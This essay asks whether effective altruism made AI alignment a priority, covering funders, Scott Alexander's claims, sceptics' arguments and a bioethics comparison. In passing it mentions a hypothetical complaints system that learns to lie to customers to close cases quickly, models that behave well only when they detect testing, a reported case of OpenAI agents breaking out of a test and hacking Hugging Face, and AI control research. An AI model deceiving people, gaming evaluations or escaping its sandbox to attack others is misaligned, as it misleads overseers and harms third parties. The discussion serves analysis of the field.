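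Anthropic's wealth may make the movement more dependent on the company even as some of the company's old allies turn away. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They held about $99 billion in shares before the listing, so the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares.

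Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review its safety claims. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but several other safety organisations have no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that other people should lead the opposition.

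### Attacks from Washington

The Trump administration treats Anthropic and effective altruism as close allies. During the Pentagon's dispute with the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the US military into submission. The Pentagon later agreed to use OpenAI's models for classified work, Vox Media reported. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

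These attacks also serve a political purpose. The administration wants to prevent AI regulation, which it fears would help China and hurt the stock market. Forlini explains that linking concern about AI to an unpopular and mostly left-leaning movement is a way to discredit that concern before it leads to new laws. By then, however, many safety advocates wanted governments to restrain Anthropic as well as its competitors. In a Politico poll taken around that time, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

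## Would alignment have become a priority anyway?

Before 2023, effective altruists and their allies provided most of independent groups' funding for AI safety work. Governments have since contributed large sums, and companies have built safety teams that don't depend on donors. No one can directly test whether governments and companies would have done this without the movement, but people on both sides have made arguments specific enough to check.

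### Who paid for the field

Open Philanthropy spent about $1.2 million on technical AI safety in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017, including $30 million for OpenAI. Its spending peaked at about $82 million in 2021. Annual totals vary partly because it often made multi-year grants, such as its 2021 grant to Stuart Russell's centre. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety at about $336 million, or 12% of everything it had given away by then. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was the second-largest funder, giving about $30 million to AI safety in 2023.

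Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund briefly rivalled them both. It opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety projects about $32 million by August, according to the same overview, although a count of named grants comes to about $19 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many groups had to return money they received after 11 August. Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen by half, and it spent only about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

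The collapse is a small test of what happens when a big donor disappears. Tallinn's fund more than doubled its giving across all its causes, from $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, so one donor partly replaced another. But because Tallinn had been worried about AI since before the movement had a name, his response doesn't show that ordinary foundations would have stepped in.

Governments had given the subject very little money before ChatGPT. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. With smaller American and European programmes, the public money comes to roughly $340 million, though much of this is announced budgets that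 may not have been spent yet.

Figures from the biggest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, suggest that philanthropists still commit more money than governments, though some people have concluded from these sums that governments overtook them around 2023. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total, $519 million, is well above that of all the public programmes together. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

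These totals depend heavily on what people count. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $111.2 million from outside funders, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's own figure is more than two and a half times that amount, probably because it covers more kinds of work. Tallies of public grants also miss some grants. One puts all interpretability grants ever made at about $1 million, but Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI alone $2.6 million for interpretability in 2023.

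The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main private funders as they stood in mid-2026. Many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
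| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that backed Anthropic in 2021 under another name |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year around 2023, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover offices, computers and other costs. If the estimate is roughly right, Open Philanthropy was then spending more on AI safety than the leading companies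 spent on their safety teams.

That is very unlikely to be true in 2026, even with Coefficient Giving's extra money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If it monitored $1 billion worth of computing in a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million, six times the old estimate for all four companies.

The billion dollars in funding for 2026 is also poor evidence that the movement made alignment a priority, because the companies had already made it one by then. Coefficient Giving attributes its increase partly to rapid progress in AI and the growing revenue of AI companies. The much smaller sums from before 2023 are more relevant.

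### Did effective altruists found the field?

Scott Alexander made the strongest claim for the movement in 2023, just after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that effective altruism had "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing", and that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Altman, Bill Gates and hundreds of others had since endorsed the field.

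Alexander credits the movement with anything it paid for or did, but this rule lets several parties each claim full credit for the same achievement. For example, Open Philanthropy and American taxpayers each paid for part of the National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine learning, so both the movement and the taxpayers could claim the whole programme.

Animal welfare campaigns had persuaded farms to move about 800 million hens out of cages, but he credited effective altruism with only 400 million because some of the campaigning groups had no connection to the movement. He made no similar deduction for AI, although many of the people involved were rationalists, academics or company scientists.

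The claim also depends on how broadly Alexander defines effective altruism. "Founded" is fair if he includes the rationalists, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were working on the problem by the early 2000s, but wrong if he means only the movement that took its name in 2011. "Incubated" is much easier to defend, because Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder within two years of its first AI grant and remained so.

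The list of converts is weaker evidence of effective altruism's influence. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind before the movement existed, and his co-founder Shane Legg was already worried about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio had both heard the argument for AI risk years earlier, but they changed their minds only when AI improved.

Some of Alexander's other entries have aged badly. He credited the movement with helping to persuade OpenAI to devote 20% of its resources to aligning superintelligence, but OpenAI had promised 20% of its existing computing power, and former staff say the alignment team never got it. He also wrote that the movement still had majority control of Anthropic through its trustees, but the founders had majority control of the board when the company listed its shares three years later.

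Critics within the movement objected that Alexander was listing gains in power as if they were gains in safety. One judged that eight of his eleven entries on AI mostly described effective altruists and their allies gaining influence, such as by getting seats on OpenAI's board, while a defender counted three such entries. They disagreed, for instance, about whether founding a field is an achievement in itself or only a way to gain influence over it.

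The critics also said Alexander had left out the harm the movement may have done, including by helping OpenAI in its early years. By the movement's own arithmetic, this harm could outweigh the lives it has saved. Alexander estimated that its charities had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. That is 0.0025% of the world's population, so if the movement's work on AI had raised the risk of human extinction by even 0.0025 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel out those lives. Nobody can measure a change that small, or tell whether the risk rose or fell. The objection doesn't imply that the movement had less influence, however, since anyone who blames effective altruists for the race between AI companies attributes as much influence to them as Alexander does.

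Campos and Schiff make the claim more carefully, attributing the spread of concern about extreme AI risks among leading companies in the 2010s partly to the community's distinctive culture and closeness to major donors. In their account, members working inside those companies were then well placed when generative AI made the subject mainstream. This explanation depends on both the community and the technology. But the community they describe includes MIRI and Bostrom's institute, so we can't tell from their explanation how much effective altruism, the younger movement, added.

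### The sceptics' case

The simplest reason to think alignment would have become a priority anyway is that companies need it to sell their products. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users got it to post racist messages, and the company could see that this was bad for business without any philosophical argument.

This argument is very strong for faults that customers can see. It is weaker for a model that behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. A company might sell such a model for years without losing a customer. Legal liability gives the company some reason to look harder, but courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or kill the people who could sue.

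Sceptics also point to the number of academics who were doing relevant work without calling it alignment. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, and 1% of their work bears on alignment. If that work is worth only a fifth as much as research aimed directly at the problem, it still equals the output of 180 full-time alignment researchers, compared with about 400 people in the whole alignment field in 2022.

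The answer depends almost entirely on assumptions such as the share of the work that is relevant, which nobody has measured. If that share is 0.1%, the estimate falls from 180 researchers to 18. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of this kind in which academia contributes roughly as much as the movement. But it suggests that academics normally had only about $1 million a year for AI safety research from sources outside the movement, because many of the best-known university groups took Open Philanthropy's money.

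Some alignment researchers reply that people trying to solve a different problem will rarely solve alignment by accident. One guessed that effective altruists and their colleagues had done about 70% of the useful work, though he was judging his own side.

The sceptics' best argument is that progress in AI would have made alignment a priority anyway. A keyword search finds 351 preprints on AI safety in 2021, 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety fell by nearly half between 2021 and 2023, while the number of papers more than doubled. If donors alone had driven the growth, one would expect the number of papers to rise and fall with their spending.

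Papers might follow funding after a delay. A student who got a fellowship in 2019 may well have published most of their papers after 2022. Words like "alignment" also became fashionable, so some authors may have relabelled work they would have done anyway. AI Impacts' surveys found that AI researchers had become much more supportive of safety research before ChatGPT came out. Still, ChatGPT explains a jump after 2022 more easily than grants do, since it affected people who had never received a grant.

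There was hardly any research on controlling superintelligent machines for decades after *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984), although sceptics sometimes argue that films had already made everyone aware of dangerous machines. Newspapers' frequent use of Terminator pictures also made the subject harder to take seriously. A familiar story can make people readier to believe a warning, but someone still has to turn the warning into a problem that a graduate student can work on.

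The advocates' defenders are also wrong to treat good predictions as proof of influence, because people can foresee a change without helping to cause it. A Vox journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 feared that speculation about AI was distracting people from poverty and animal suffering. Eleven years later, when he was working for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had been badly wrong and now trusted this community's forecasts much more. He makes a good case that they saw what was coming. A reader who was sceptical of the movement's AI work granted that it had been right about AI's progress, but saw little sign that it had changed what companies or governments did.

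### AI without the early advocates

One way to test these arguments is to imagine AI developing with no early advocates. In the most detailed attempt, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither Hinton nor Russell becomes worried. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but they sell them quietly as office software, and customers have to deal with the bad output themselves.

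In a hypothetical history without effective altruism, a telephone company in 2025 rewards its automated complaints system for closing cases quickly, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, then buys software to track such problems. A year later, a few laboratories start paying for research on making models stick to their objectives, because breakdowns are expensive. They market the results as "variance control", and no one considers that a model might be hiding what it can do.

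In the scenario, companies discover late that bigger models work much better. By then chips are so cheap and plentiful that AI improves faster than it did in reality. By 2028 automated systems run much of the economy, and hardly anyone has studied how to control them.

Its author admits that a made-up story is not evidence. The story also can't test effective altruism's influence, because it imagines a world in which nobody is worried about alignment. A world without the movement would still have had Russell and Legg, who did not get their concerns from it. The story does illustrate how a company could fix one fault after another, for good commercial reasons, without asking what the faults had in common.

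Other people think a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like this one. Computers were beating chess champions in the 1990s, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were already predicting when machines would overtake people. Yudkowsky may have introduced DeepMind's founders to their first big investor, but ambitious founders and rich investors were already looking for each other. On this view, AI would be six months to a year behind where it is now.

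People who think the advocates were important reply that technologies don't develop on a fixed schedule. Solar power was neglected for a couple of decades after the 1970s, when it might have advanced much faster with more investment. They have a point, but solar panels then had to compete with cheap fuel, while language models were useful almost as soon as they worked. Even people who think little would have changed without the advocates expect that there would have been less work on alignment.

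### What the Rockefeller Foundation bought

Philanthropists have tried to build research fields before. The Rockefeller Foundation backed early molecular biology, and historians still dispute how much its support caused the field to emerge. The foundation also helped start bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine. Bioethics resembles AI safety more closely than molecular biology does, because outsiders were telling an established profession what to worry about.

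Luke Muehlhauser studied the growth of bioethics in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). For decades American doctors had been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. New treatments in the 1960s, such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment on men with syphilis raised questions that doctors had little interest in answering. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time.

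The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for another in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had books and reports ready. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

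Muehlhauser estimated that donors and other early funders had spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. He had the impression that it would have grown "much more slowly" without philanthropists, but said this was hard to know. New technology and public scandals created demand for experts, and the donors had made sure some were available.

Something similar happened in AI. When ChatGPT frightened Bengio, he had already read Russell's book, and Russell was running a donor-funded centre. When governments wanted to test models for dangerous abilities, researchers had already been thinking about how to do it. One important difference is that American doctors had largely abandoned medical ethics, whereas AI companies had people like Legg from the beginning.

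Europe gives a hint of what bioethics might have looked like without its American founders. Doctors' associations there never gave up their authority over medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in the main decisions. New treatments raised the same moral questions in Europe as in the United States, so the questions were addressed there too, but by different people who gave different answers. American bioethicists, for example, tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques.

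Open Philanthropy also looked at fields that stayed small. Supporters of cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, courted the public before they had done much science and were rude about the scientists in neighbouring fields. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology, who wanted to build machines from individual molecules, did much the same. Muehlhauser thought the resulting hostility might have stunted both fields. In the early 2010s alignment was in some danger of being stunted in the same way. The Puerto Rico conference and the money for Berkeley helped to prevent this by giving the problem to people whom computer scientists already respected.

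Muehlhauser had reason to hope that field-building worked, since his employer was about to spend a lot of money on it. He also chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk and because people had written a lot about them, and historians write more about fields that succeeded. His study shows that donors can speed up a field, but not how often they try and fail.

### Whether, when and in what form

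The question of whether alignment would have become a priority anyway mixes together several effects that effective altruism might have had. The movement might have affected whether anyone worked on the problem at all, or only when they started or what kind of work they did.

Companies would certainly have worked on alignment in the everyday sense of making products follow instructions. They would very probably also have taken up the problem of AI systems that deceive people or resist control at some point in the 2020s. Legg, Russell and Hinton all came to worry about this without effective altruism, and once OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, somebody was bound to ask how to prevent it from happening again.

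Meta is a useful comparison because its head of AI research ridiculed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and none of its leaders signed the 2023 statement. It still set up a team for the alignment and safety of superintelligence in 2025. But by then its rivals had made such teams normal, and others had trained people it could hire, so its example can't show what the industry would have done if every company had been like Meta.

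The movement's effect on timing looks larger, but a rough calculation suggests it was limited. The field had perhaps 30 people in 2015 and 400 in 2022. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, its members did about 1,000 person-years of work over those seven years. The field of 2025, with about 1,100 people, did that much in one year. So even if everyone who worked on AI safety before ChatGPT had waited until afterwards, the later field could in principle have made up the lost work in about a year.

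Without effective altruism, alignment would have taken longer to become a priority. The newcomers of 2023 needed supervisors, and only people who had started earlier could supervise them. Some questions also take years to answer, however many people work on them. A delay of two to four years seems a reasonable guess, which would leave the field in 2026 roughly where it was in 2023. That delay would matter a great deal if powerful AI is close, but very little if it is decades away.

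The movement probably had its greatest effect on the form the work took. Redwood Research, which began in 2021, pioneered AI control, the practice of planning for a model that works against its makers. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund gave it about $32 million between 2021 and 2023. It is hard to think of another donor who would have paid for such work in 2021, when the best chatbots could barely keep track of a conversation. A company interested only in its customers would have had no reason to plan for its own product working against it. Five years later, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving was recommending more than $70 million to expand Redwood's work.

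Early advocates also steered people towards work that achieved little. In one list of the field's milestones, theory and grand strategy make up 67% of the entries up to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 onwards. The early share comes from only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years far more thoroughly, so the growing number of entries partly reflects better record-keeping. But the change in direction is real, and in 2024 MIRI itself gave up most of its research in favour of public communication and policy. A field that began later, among people who built neural networks for a living, might have skipped much of the abstract theory, but it would probably also have been slower to suspect that its own models were lying.
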